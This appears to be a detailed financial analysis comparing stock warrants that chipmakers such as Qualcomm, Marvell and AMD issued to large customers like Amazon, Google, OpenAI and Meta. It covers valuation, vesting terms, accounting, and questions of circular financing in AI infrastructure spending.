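Qualcomm could have offered Amazon a cash discount for buying in volume. The table compares a 2.4% discount on $60 billion of purchases with the 21.25 million shares Amazon would earn from those purchases. It ignores interest and assumes Amazon holds the warrant until 2036.

| Qualcomm's share price in 2036 | Cost of a 2.4% cash discount | Cost of the warrant shares |
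|---|---|---|
| $120 | $1.44 billion | Nothing |
| $180 | $1.44 billion | $398 million |
| $250 | $1.44 billion | $1.89 billion |
| $350 | $1.44 billion | $4.01 billion |

The warrant costs Qualcomm's shareholders more than the discount if the share price ends above about $229, which takes growth of only 3% a year from $170. But the warrant costs them the most when their shares have risen the most. A discount would reduce the cash Qualcomm receives from every order, including in the early years, when it has to pay for wafers and memory before it sells the chips.

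Amazon takes on the opposite risk. It could buy $60 billion of chips and still get nothing from the warrant if Qualcomm's phone business collapsed.

#### What a seller without a track record gains

The warrant suits Qualcomm because the company still has to prove itself as a supplier. It gave up on server chips in 2018, and its new products have little history in large data centers. It needs a well-known customer to reassure others, and the warrant lets it pay for that with stock instead of cash. Qualcomm also avoids publishing a lower price that Microsoft or Meta might ask for, though both can read the warrant's terms and ask for something similar.

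The warrant does not protect Amazon if the chips perform worse than expected. In that case Amazon would probably buy fewer of them and earn fewer shares, and those shares would be worth less. A refund if the chips missed a performance target would protect Amazon much better. The warrant also isn't clear evidence that Qualcomm's managers are confident, because if they were sure the share price would double, a cash discount would be cheaper for Qualcomm.

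#### What a powerful buyer gains

Amazon can ask for such terms because it buys so much equipment. Its servers and networking equipment at the end of 2025 had originally cost $172 billion, up $59 billion in a year, according to its annual report (Amazon, 2026). That one-year increase was almost as large as the $60 billion that Amazon could spend with Qualcomm over ten years. According to the report's *Commitments and Contingencies* note, no vendor accounted for 10% or more of Amazon's purchases in 2025, although those purchases include goods for its online store.

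Amazon can also raise a supplier's share price by choosing it, as it probably did with Qualcomm's on the day of the announcement. The warrant gives Amazon a small part of that increase, which a cash discount would not have done.

### What happened with Amazon's earlier warrants

Amazon has collected warrants from suppliers for years, and at least one chip company's warrant vested in full. Credo, which makes high-speed cables and connectivity chips, issued that warrant in fiscal 2022 to the same Amazon company that now holds Qualcomm's. It covered 4.1 million shares at $10.74 each, and the last shares vested when Amazon's payments reached $201 million.

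Credo's *Revenue Recognition* note (2025) values each right at $4.65, using the Black–Scholes formula with 40% volatility. The whole warrant is therefore worth about $19 million, or 9.5% of the $201 million. That is more than three times the estimated rate for Qualcomm's warrant. Credo was a small company with less bargaining power than Qualcomm.

Only 1.1 million of the shares had vested by April 2024, about two years after Credo issued the warrant. The other 3 million vested in the next twelve months. Credo's deduction from revenue rose accordingly, from $1.2 million in fiscal 2023 to $3.9 million in 2024 and $13.2 million in 2025. Its sales were also growing, with revenue of $170 million in the quarter to 3 May 2025, up 180% from a year earlier (Credo, 2025).

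One could argue that Credo's warrant caused this growth. Credo offered one share for about every $49 of payments, while Qualcomm offers one for every $2,824 if vesting is even. Credo's shares traded above $40 for part of fiscal 2025. At $40, each $1 million of payments earned Amazon shares with an intrinsic value of almost $600,000. Qualcomm's shares would have to reach about $1,850 to give Amazon as large a rebate.

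But Credo's sales kept growing after Amazon had earned its last share. Credo (2026) reported revenue of $479 million for the quarter to 1 August 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier. This suggests that demand for its products mattered more than the warrant. However, the revenue comes from all of Credo's customers, so Amazon's own purchases could have fallen.

Astera Labs, which makes chips that clean up and resend data signals inside servers, also gave Amazon a warrant before listing its shares in 2024. Its revenue rose from $116 million in 2023 (Astera Labs, 2024) to about $396 million in 2024. But according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Amazon had been Astera's first major customer, initially for ordinary cloud computing rather than AI. Astera was therefore rewarding a customer that already knew its products.

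The same is true of Marvell, which announced an expanded five-year agreement with Amazon in December 2024. Bloomberg Intelligence put Amazon's warrant at about 3.9 million shares, less than half a percent of the 874 million Marvell shares outstanding in March (Marvell, 2026). Marvell told shareholders that its data-center revenue exceeded $6 billion in fiscal 2026. But the company was already making custom chips for all four large US cloud companies, according to its 2025 proxy statement (*DEF 14A*), so Amazon's warrant can explain at most part of the growth in that revenue.

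#### Why this record can't show cause

A warrant that vests with purchases will always look successful if the customer buys a lot, even if the customer would have bought as much without it. Full vesting doesn't always show that the purchases took place, because the seller can waive the remaining conditions, as Plug Power did in 2020.

Amazon also has good reason to ask for warrants from suppliers it already plans to use heavily, whose sales would rise even if the warrants had no effect. And Credo, Astera and Marvell all sell parts for AI data centers, where spending grew very quickly over these years.

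Payment records could provide better evidence. If warrants influence Amazon, its orders should cluster when it is close to both a vesting threshold and a deadline, then slow once all the shares have vested. One could also compare Amazon's payments to similar suppliers with and without warrants. However, suppliers rarely publish one customer's payments in enough detail for either test.

### How Amazon accounts for the shares it earns

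Amazon generally treats payments and rebates from suppliers as reductions in the price of what it buys, including equipment. When it can reasonably estimate a volume rebate, it records a portion as it moves toward the purchase threshold. The policy doesn't mention warrants, but a warrant that Amazon earns through purchases works much like a volume rebate.

Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of chips and earns rights worth $24 million. Under this policy, it would record the chips at $976 million and the rights as a separate asset. If it depreciated the chips evenly over five years, its yearly expense would be $195.2 million instead of $200 million. The warrant would therefore slightly raise the operating profit of Amazon's cloud business.

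According to its annual report, Amazon records changes in the fair value of its equity warrants under "Other income (expense), net", so later changes in the value of the rights would appear there. Its warrants from all companies had a total fair value of $2.7 billion at the end of 2025. Qualcomm's full warrant, at about $1.7 billion, would be a large addition.

Amazon and Qualcomm would then report different values for the same rights, because Amazon is probably the only one that has to update its figure. The estimated value of the 3.75 million vested shares fell from about $249 million at the announcement to $204 million on 5 November. If Amazon's own estimates were the same, it would report a $45 million loss, but Qualcomm would report no matching gain.

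### Is this circular financing?

In circular financing, a seller provides money that its customer uses to buy the seller's products. The seller reports the sales as revenue even though it supplied some of the cash, and those sales may stop when the funding does. Rooprai reported that deals like Qualcomm's had led some investors to ask how closely the finances of AI companies are linked.

In November 2026 the European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes it hard to judge the underlying demand for AI. The US Federal Reserve published its own financial stability report the same month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that seven companies had $3 trillion in AI commitments that did not appear on their balance sheets as debt. Their leases, contracts and guarantees had grown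 faster than their borrowing.

A Fed report describes one kind of circular deal, according to a Chinese summary, 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026). Makers of AI processors often guarantee the processors' future value, which helps smaller companies borrow to buy them. The chipmakers and large cloud companies also often take stakes in these buyers. In a downturn, the chipmakers and cloud companies could lose much more than their balance sheets suggest.

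#### How Nvidia supports OpenAI

Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are the best-known example. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's data centers as OpenAI built them. By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment" (The News International, *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, 2026). Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026).

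Nvidia then turned to guarantees. In July, The News International described a reported plan for Nvidia to guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data center. Rooprai and Varghese's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* puts the later agreement at up to $105 billion, for a project in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing. That agreement is a backstop, meaning Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to meet its obligations.

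#### Where the money goes in Qualcomm's deal

Amazon pays for Qualcomm's chips from its own funds. At the end of 2025, it had $123 billion in cash and easily sold securities, about twice the purchases required for the warrant to vest in full. It may also borrow from bond investors, but the reported terms include no loan, guarantee or cash investment from Qualcomm.

On a $1 billion order, Amazon pays Qualcomm $1 billion for the chips and, if it later exercises the warrant for cash, another $57 million for the shares it earned. Qualcomm would pay Amazon cash only for something else, such as cloud services.

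| | Nvidia and OpenAI | Qualcomm and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip company provides | A $30 billion investment and a backstop of up to $105 billion | A warrant for up to 25 million new shares |
| Who pays for the computing equipment | OpenAI and its partners, with Nvidia's support | Amazon, from its own funds |
| What the chip company could lose if the customer runs out of money | Future sales, its investment and payments under the backstop | Future sales and any unpaid bills |

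Amazon has no reason to buy chips it doesn't need just to earn the warrant shares. An unnecessary $1 billion order would leave it about $976 million worse off, minus whatever it recovered by reselling the chips. Amazon's orders are therefore good evidence that it wants the chips, though the warrant may have influenced which supplier it chose.

### Where the criticism still applies

The price on Qualcomm's invoices is higher than the real price, and the deduction from revenue may correct only part of the difference. If the shares reach $350, Amazon will gain about $67 million on the rights it earned with each $1 billion order, while Qualcomm will have subtracted only about $24 million from revenue. An investor who relied on reported revenue would overestimate what Amazon paid for the chips.

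The warrant also links the two companies' fortunes. If demand for AI fell, Amazon would probably buy fewer chips, Qualcomm's shares would fall and Amazon's warrant would lose value. The loss would hardly matter to Amazon, since even the full $1.7 billion is little more than 1% of its cash and securities. Qualcomm would be hurt more, mainly by losing orders from a very large customer. The risk to the wider market is greater if many AI companies hold stakes in their suppliers and those stakes all lose value together.

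#### Qualcomm's spending on Amazon's cloud

Some money flows back to Amazon, because Qualcomm plans to use more of Amazon's cloud services for chip design. Burke says this completes a "circular commerce structure". Marvell made a similar promise when it expanded its own agreement with Amazon (Marvell, 2024).

Such purchases are a problem if the companies inflate them to increase each other's sales. Suppose Qualcomm bought $100 million of cloud services it didn't need, and Amazon spent the money on an extra $100 million of chips. Both would report $100 million more in sales, but neither would gain cash from the exchange. Under US accounting rules, Qualcomm would have to subtract any overpayment for the services from its chip revenue, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it had overpaid.

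Nothing in the reported terms suggests this is happening, though Qualcomm has not disclosed the amount. Chip designers need a lot of computing power, and many already rent it.

#### Amazon's own investments

Amazon also funds some of the demand for its data centers. By the end of 2025 it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, buys cloud services from Amazon and uses Amazon's chips. If Amazon bought Qualcomm chips to serve Anthropic, Anthropic could be paying for that service partly with money Amazon had invested in it.

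That is a small sum compared with the roughly $244 billion of future services, mostly cloud, that customers had committed to buy from Amazon as of the end of 2025. Some of those customers depend on funding from investors who are enthusiastic about AI. If that funding stopped, Amazon would need fewer chips, and a 2.4% rebate would give it little reason to keep ordering them from Qualcomm.

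## How does it compare with other chipmaker warrants of 2025 and 2026?

Qualcomm's warrant costs shareholders much less than the two AMD issued to OpenAI and Meta, mainly because Amazon pays close to the market price for each share, while OpenAI and Meta pay one cent. Marvell's warrant for Google is the most similar. It came 16 days before Qualcomm's and also has an exercise price near the market price, but Marvell published the contract, which shows how many shares Google earns for each purchase.

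### Marvell's warrant for Google

On 29 July 2026 Marvell agreed to develop custom chips for Google, according to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026). The chips will work alongside the TPU, Google's own AI processor, and include inference accelerators and controllers for storage, memory and networking. On 18 August Marvell issued Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. The warrant covers 6.7% of the 877 million shares Marvell had outstanding, nearly three times the proportion Qualcomm's warrant covers.

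The exercise price of Google's Marvell warrant was probably a few percent below the market price. Marvell's shares jumped about 10% on the morning after the issue, according to Webull's *Google's Marvell Warrant Doesn't Fully Vest Until Google Buys $120 Billion*. A price target in *Marvell Gave Google a $12 Billion Stock Warrant. Here's What It Means* (Diaz, 2026) implies a share price of about $237 a few days later. If the shares had kept their gain until then, they were trading near $215 before the news, about 4% above the exercise price.

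Google would pay $12.2 billion to buy all the shares the warrant covers. Diaz also wrote that the warrant "could be worth as much as $12.2 billion", which confuses the purchase price with the warrant's value, the same mistake made about Qualcomm's $4 billion. At a share price of $237, the full warrant would have had an intrinsic value of about $1.8 billion.

#### How Google earns the shares

Google only has to wait to receive 1,360,867 of the shares. Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) releases them in four quarterly installments, and the first 340,216 vested on 18 November 2026. Google can't sell these shares to outsiders until November 2027 unless it first approves the production version of a custom chip called Kestrel.

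The other 57.6 million shares vest in 240 tranches of about 240,000. Google earns one tranche for each $500 million of qualifying revenue that Marvell records between August 2026 and 29 January 2033, and the last tranche vests when that revenue reaches $120 billion. Marvell used a similar method in its 2024 warrant for Amazon, where about 3.9 million of 4.18 million shares depended on revenue, according to Marvell (2024).

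Because the steps are small, Google has little reason to rush or delay an order to reach the next step. Purchases of $10 billion would earn it 20 tranches, or 4.8 million shares. If it stopped at $10.4 billion, it would get no shares for the last $400 million, a small part of the total.

The $120 billion is the threshold for full vesting, like Qualcomm's $60 billion, and Marvell describes the purchases that count toward it as "discretionary". To reach it, Google would have to buy about $18.5 billion of qualifying chips a year for six and a half years. Webull puts Marvell's revenue from all customers at $2.4 billion in a record quarter, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate, so Google's purchases alone would have to be nearly twice Marvell's current revenue. Amazon would need to buy an average of $6 billion a year from Qualcomm, about 15% of Qualcomm's current revenue.

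#### What a tranche is worth

At a share price of $230, one tranche has an intrinsic value of 240,042 × ($230 − $206.58), or about $5.6 million. That is an effective rebate of 1.1% on the $500 million that earns it.

The fair value is several times higher because Google has until August 2033 to exercise. Each right is worth about $110 under Black–Scholes, using the same volatility (35%) and interest rate (4%) as for Qualcomm, but seven years to expiry and a dividend yield of 0.1%. A tranche is worth $26 million, a rebate of 5.3%. By the same method, Amazon's rebate on further purchases from Qualcomm is about 2.4%, assuming even vesting.

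The gap is probably wider. According to Diaz, Marvell's shares had traded between $61 and $330 over the previous year, which suggests that 35% volatility is too low. At 50% volatility, each right is worth about $134 and the rebate rises to 6.4%.

#### Which purchases count

For a chip to qualify under the contract, Marvell must have developed it for Google under a written agreement, and Google must have the right to decide whether Marvell may sell it to anyone else. The two companies can also agree in writing to add other products.

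Suppose Google buys $300 million of a custom memory controller that Marvell can't sell without Google's permission, and $200 million of standard networking chips that any customer can order. Only the $300 million counts toward the warrant. The networking chips wouldn't count even if Google had exclusive use of one feature in them, because its control must cover the whole product.

This rule rewards purchases that are riskier for Marvell. A custom chip occupies Marvell's engineers for years and may have no other buyer, so Marvell depends on Google ordering it in large volumes. Qualcomm's list of qualifying purchases is broader, and the reported terms don't require Amazon to control the sale of what it buys.

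#### Why the count leaves out the warrant's own cost

Marvell has to subtract the value of its warrant from its reported revenue, as Qualcomm does. If vesting depended on reported revenue, this deduction would delay vesting.

For example, suppose Google pays $500 million for chips and Marvell deducts $26 million for the tranche. Marvell would report $474 million, and Google would have to buy about $28 million more before the tranche vested. Over the life of the warrant, the threshold would rise from $120 billion to about $127 billion. The threshold would also depend on Marvell's accounting estimates. If Marvell assumed higher volatility, the deduction would grow and Google would earn its shares later.

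The contract avoids this by adding the deduction back before counting revenue. It still subtracts ordinary rebates, refunds, credits and returns, since these reduce what Google pays. Marvell must send Google the count within 30 days of each quarter's end. If the two companies can't agree on it, Google can ask for an independent accounting firm to decide.

#### Limits on holding and selling the shares

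Google can't exercise the warrant if doing so would take its holding above 4.999% of Marvell's shares, just under the level at which investors normally have to disclose a stake. But Google can raise the cap with 61 days' notice, or sell some shares and then exercise more of the warrant.

Google also has to sell slowly. Each day, it may sell no more than 10% of the stock's average daily trading volume over the previous ten trading days, except through block trades and underwritten offerings. This protects other shareholders from a sudden price drop if Google sells a large holding.

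If another company bought Marvell, it would take over the warrant with the same vesting conditions. Google wouldn't receive unvested shares early, and its purchases of the buyer's existing products wouldn't count toward vesting. If those purchases did count, and the buyer already sold Google billions of dollars' worth of chips, Google could get much closer to earning the next tranches without spending anything extra.

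### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in graphics processors (GPUs) for AI, issued OpenAI a warrant on 5 October 2025 for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding in January 2026, according to AMD (2026), so the warrant covers shares equal to 9.8% of that total.

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) measures purchases in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power that AI companies use to describe the size of their computing systems. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450-series GPUs, and the last requires purchases of six gigawatts. OpenAI can buy the GPUs directly or through other companies, such as cloud providers.

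AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. After a tranche vests, OpenAI must still meet further technical and commercial conditions before exercising it. Any shares OpenAI hasn't earned lapse when the warrant expires on 5 October 2030, or sooner if AMD ends the supply agreement early because OpenAI has broken it.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and AMD announce multibillion dollar partnership* reported that OpenAI had committed to buying all six gigawatts, but the filing describes a binding commitment for only the first. As in Amazon's deal with Qualcomm, the larger figure is the amount the customer must buy to earn every share.

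AMD's contract is more direct than Marvell's about the warrant's purpose, calling it "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement". It also says the two companies will treat the warrant as a sales discount or allowance for tax purposes. These terms fit the view of customer warrants as price cuts, although they don't prove that OpenAI would have bought less without one.

#### How far OpenAI has got

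AMD began volume shipments of the MI455X, part of the MI450 series, in the September quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Meta were among the customers that had started using their first Helios racks, AMD's cabinet-sized AI systems, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on AMD's earnings call.

OpenAI had almost certainly not earned its first tranche by the end of that quarter. AMD's data-center revenue was $8.5 billion, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD expected its AI products to overtake server processors only in the December quarter, so AI must have brought in less than half of that revenue, or under $4.3 billion from all customers.

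When discussing its later deal with Meta, AMD said it expected "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to MarketBeat. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, the $4.3 billion, which several customers shared, would pay for less than half a gigawatt. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the December quarter, so OpenAI's first gigawatt will probably not be complete before 2027.

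According to Eastmoney, AMD's customer warrants have caused large non-cash changes in fair value that affected its official profit but not its adjusted profit or free cash flow. This suggests AMD revalues at least some of the rights as its share price moves. With a one-cent exercise price, each $1 rise in the stock adds almost $160 million to the value of 160 million vested rights. Qualcomm can probably avoid such swings by keeping Amazon's warrant at its September 2026 value.

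### AMD's warrant for Meta

AMD offered Meta nearly the same terms on 23 February 2026. Meta's warrant also covers 160 million shares at one cent each and is tied to six gigawatts of purchases and a final share-price target of $600. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) again describes a binding commitment for only the first gigawatt. The warrant expires in February 2031.

Meta's deal differs in a few ways. Meta was already an AMD customer, and the new deal amended a purchase agreement from May 2023. If Meta buys through another company, the GPUs must be for the sole benefit of Meta and its affiliates. Meta can also get up to 180 extra days to complete an exercise of the warrant that is waiting for regulatory approval.

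AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta together cover 320 million shares, equal to 19.6% of AMD's stock in January 2026. If the two customers earned and bought all of these shares, existing shareholders would own about 84% of the company. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote when a company privately issues 20% or more of its stock below Nasdaq's minimum price. The two warrants total just under that threshold, though Nasdaq normally counts unrelated issues separately.

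### What a one-cent exercise price gives away

A customer that pays one cent for a share receives almost the share's full value, while one that pays the market price receives only what the share gains afterward. The table shows the difference for a company whose shares trade at $200 when it issues the warrant.

| Later share price | Customer's gain per share, exercise price $0.01 | Customer's gain per share, exercise price $200 |
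|---|---|---|
| $100 | $99.99 | Nothing |
| $200 | $199.99 | Nothing |
| $300 | $299.99 | $100 |
| $600 | $599.99 | $400 |

If the stock falls from $200 to $100, a customer with a one-cent exercise price still gains $99.99 a share, while existing shareholders bear both the loss on their own shares and the dilution. If the exercise price were $200, the customer wouldn't exercise the warrant.

The Black–Scholes formula gives the same answer. When the exercise price is close to zero, the holder is practically certain to exercise, so each right is worth the share price minus any dividends the holder misses. Volatility no longer matters, because the holder has almost nothing to save by waiting.

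#### Why AMD added share-price targets

The targets give AMD's shareholders some of the protection that a market-level exercise price would have provided. If AMD's stock never reaches $600, neither customer can earn its final tranche, no matter how many GPUs it buys.

But the share-price targets determine whether the customer gets the shares, not how much it pays for them. AMD redacted the vesting schedule, so the tranche sizes are unknown, but six equal tranches would have about 26.7 million shares each. At that size, a customer that had bought all six gigawatts would get nothing from the last tranche with the stock at $599, and shares worth about $16 billion at $600. If the exercise price were instead set at the market price, the customer's gain would grow gradually as the stock rose.

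#### The rebate at $600 a share

Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to 100 billion* (2026) gives a rough value for six gigawatts of purchases. If AMD received $100 billion and its shares stood at $600, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, so Meta would get back 96% of what it had spent.

The result depends heavily on the revenue per gigawatt. At $10 billion, the six gigawatts would bring in $60 billion, and the shares would be worth more than the GPUs. At $30 billion, the rebate would be 53%. The calculation also assumes the customer keeps every share until the price reaches $600. A customer that sold the earlier tranches at lower prices would receive less.

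Even with a rebate near 100%, AMD would still collect the cash for its GPUs, and its shareholders would bear the cost of the rebate through dilution. With the stock at $600, AMD would have a market value of over $1 trillion, and one customer's 160 million shares would make up 8.9% of it. Without those shares, the same company's stock price would be about $659, so the warrant would cost existing shareholders about $59 per share.

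Comparing AMD's warrant at $600 with Qualcomm's at $180 would be unfair, because AMD's stock would have risen much further. AMD closed at $143.81 in late June 2025, about three months before the OpenAI deal, so $600 is more than four times that price. If Qualcomm's shares rose to four times the exercise price, or $645, Amazon's full warrant would be worth $12.1 billion, a 20% rebate on $60 billion. For Google and Marvell, the rebate would be 30%. AMD's rebate would still be about three to five times as large as these.

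### The four warrants side by side

Each effective rebate in the table is the warrant's intrinsic value divided by the purchases needed for full vesting. The AMD figures assume $100 billion of purchases by each customer. Google's 1.2% is higher than the 1.1% for a single tranche because it includes the shares that vest with time.

| | Qualcomm–Amazon | Marvell–Google | AMD–OpenAI | AMD–Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
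| Issued | 3 September 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 |
| Maximum shares | 25 million | 59 million | 160 million | 160 million |
| Percentage of shares outstanding | 2.3% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Exercise price | $161.26 | $206.58 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Compared with the market price | About 4% below | Roughly 4% below | Almost 100% below | Almost 100% below |
| Aggregate exercise price | $4.03 billion | $12.2 billion | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
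| What earns the shares | Agreements, orders and payments | Revenue from custom chips | GPU purchases and AMD's share price | GPU purchases and AMD's share price |
| Full-vesting threshold | $60 billion | $120 billion | 6 gigawatts and $600 a share | 6 gigawatts and $600 a share |
| Shares that vest before any purchases | 3.75 million, for an initial commitment | 1.36 million, over the first year | None | None |
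| Expires | September 2036 | August 2033 | October 2030 | February 2031 |
| Effective rebate | 0.8% at $180 | 1.2% at $230 | 96% at $600 | 96% at $600 |

The aggregate exercise price, which is what the customer would pay for all the shares, is a poor measure of a warrant's value. By that measure, Qualcomm's warrant would be about 2,500 times as valuable as either of AMD's, although AMD offered more than six times as many shares at almost no cost to the customer.

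### What Marvell disclosed and Qualcomm did not

Marvell's contract settles several points that are missing from the reported terms of Qualcomm's warrant.

| Term | Marvell–Google | Qualcomm–Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Size of later tranches | About 240,000 shares per $500 million | Only the total of 21.25 million shares |
| Shares earned for signing agreements or placing orders | None | Some, but the number is unknown |
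| Price rebates and returned chips | Reduce the count | Unknown |
| Unvested shares in a takeover | Stay unvested; the buyer takes over the warrant | Unknown |
| Limit on daily share sales | 10% of average trading volume | Unknown |
| Limit on the holder's stake | 4.999%, unless Google raises it | Unknown |

The most important gap is the tranche schedule. An investor can use Marvell's schedule to track Google's spending. If Marvell reported that 4.8 million of the performance-based shares had vested, the investor would know that Google had bought between $10 billion and $10.5 billion of qualifying chips. An investor would learn much less from the number of vested Qualcomm shares, because Amazon may have earned some of them by signing an agreement or placing an order.

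Other chipmakers also keep such details private. AMD removed the vesting schedules and exercise conditions from the contracts it published. Even Marvell left out the list of products that currently qualify, and it agreed with Google not to publish their commercial agreements unless a regulator requires it. As a result, investors can't calculate how much profit Marvell will make on a purchase, though they can calculate how many shares Google will earn on it.

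### Which terms matter most to existing shareholders

The exercise price matters most, and it was favorable to Qualcomm's shareholders. At $170 a share, the full warrant was worth about $1.7 billion. If Qualcomm had set the price at one cent, the same number of vested shares would have been worth $4.25 billion to a customer that exercised immediately. The customer would also have kept much of that value even if the stock had fallen.

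The warrants compare as follows in shares per dollar of sales, assuming even vesting and $100 billion for AMD's six gigawatts.

| Warrant | Shares earned per $1 billion of purchases | Percentage of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm–Amazon, after the first tranche | 354,000 | 0.03% |
| Marvell–Google, excluding the time-based shares | 480,000 | 0.05% |
| AMD–OpenAI and AMD–Meta | 1.6 million each | 0.10% each |

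Qualcomm is again the least generous. It also had the least financial need to offer generous terms to win a customer, because it already had about $10 billion in quarterly revenue from other products. Marvell had about one-fourth of that revenue and was negotiating with a customer that could transform its business.

The unit that measures purchases can matter almost as much over several years. AMD's customers earn shares by the gigawatt, so a price cut doesn't slow vesting. If AMD had to lower its prices by 20% to compete with Nvidia, it would receive $80 billion instead of $100 billion for the same six gigawatts and still owe 160 million shares. After a price cut, Google would have to buy more chips to earn the same number of Marvell shares, as would Amazon for the part of Qualcomm's warrant that vests with payments.

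Qualcomm's terms are weakest on shares that vest early. Amazon received 15% of the warrant at once, while Google gets 2.3% of its Marvell warrant over a year and AMD's customers get nothing until the first gigawatt. At fair value, the early shares were worth about $250 million to Amazon and $150 million to Google. Amazon made an initial purchase commitment in return. If that commitment was large, Qualcomm may have got a better deal than Marvell, whose time-based shares don't depend on purchases.

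Qualcomm also gave its customer the longest time to exercise the warrant. If Amazon's warrant lasted seven years, like Google's, the estimated value of each right would drop from about $66.50 to $60.50. The extra three years add about $150 million to the full warrant's estimated value and give Amazon more time to reach $60 billion.
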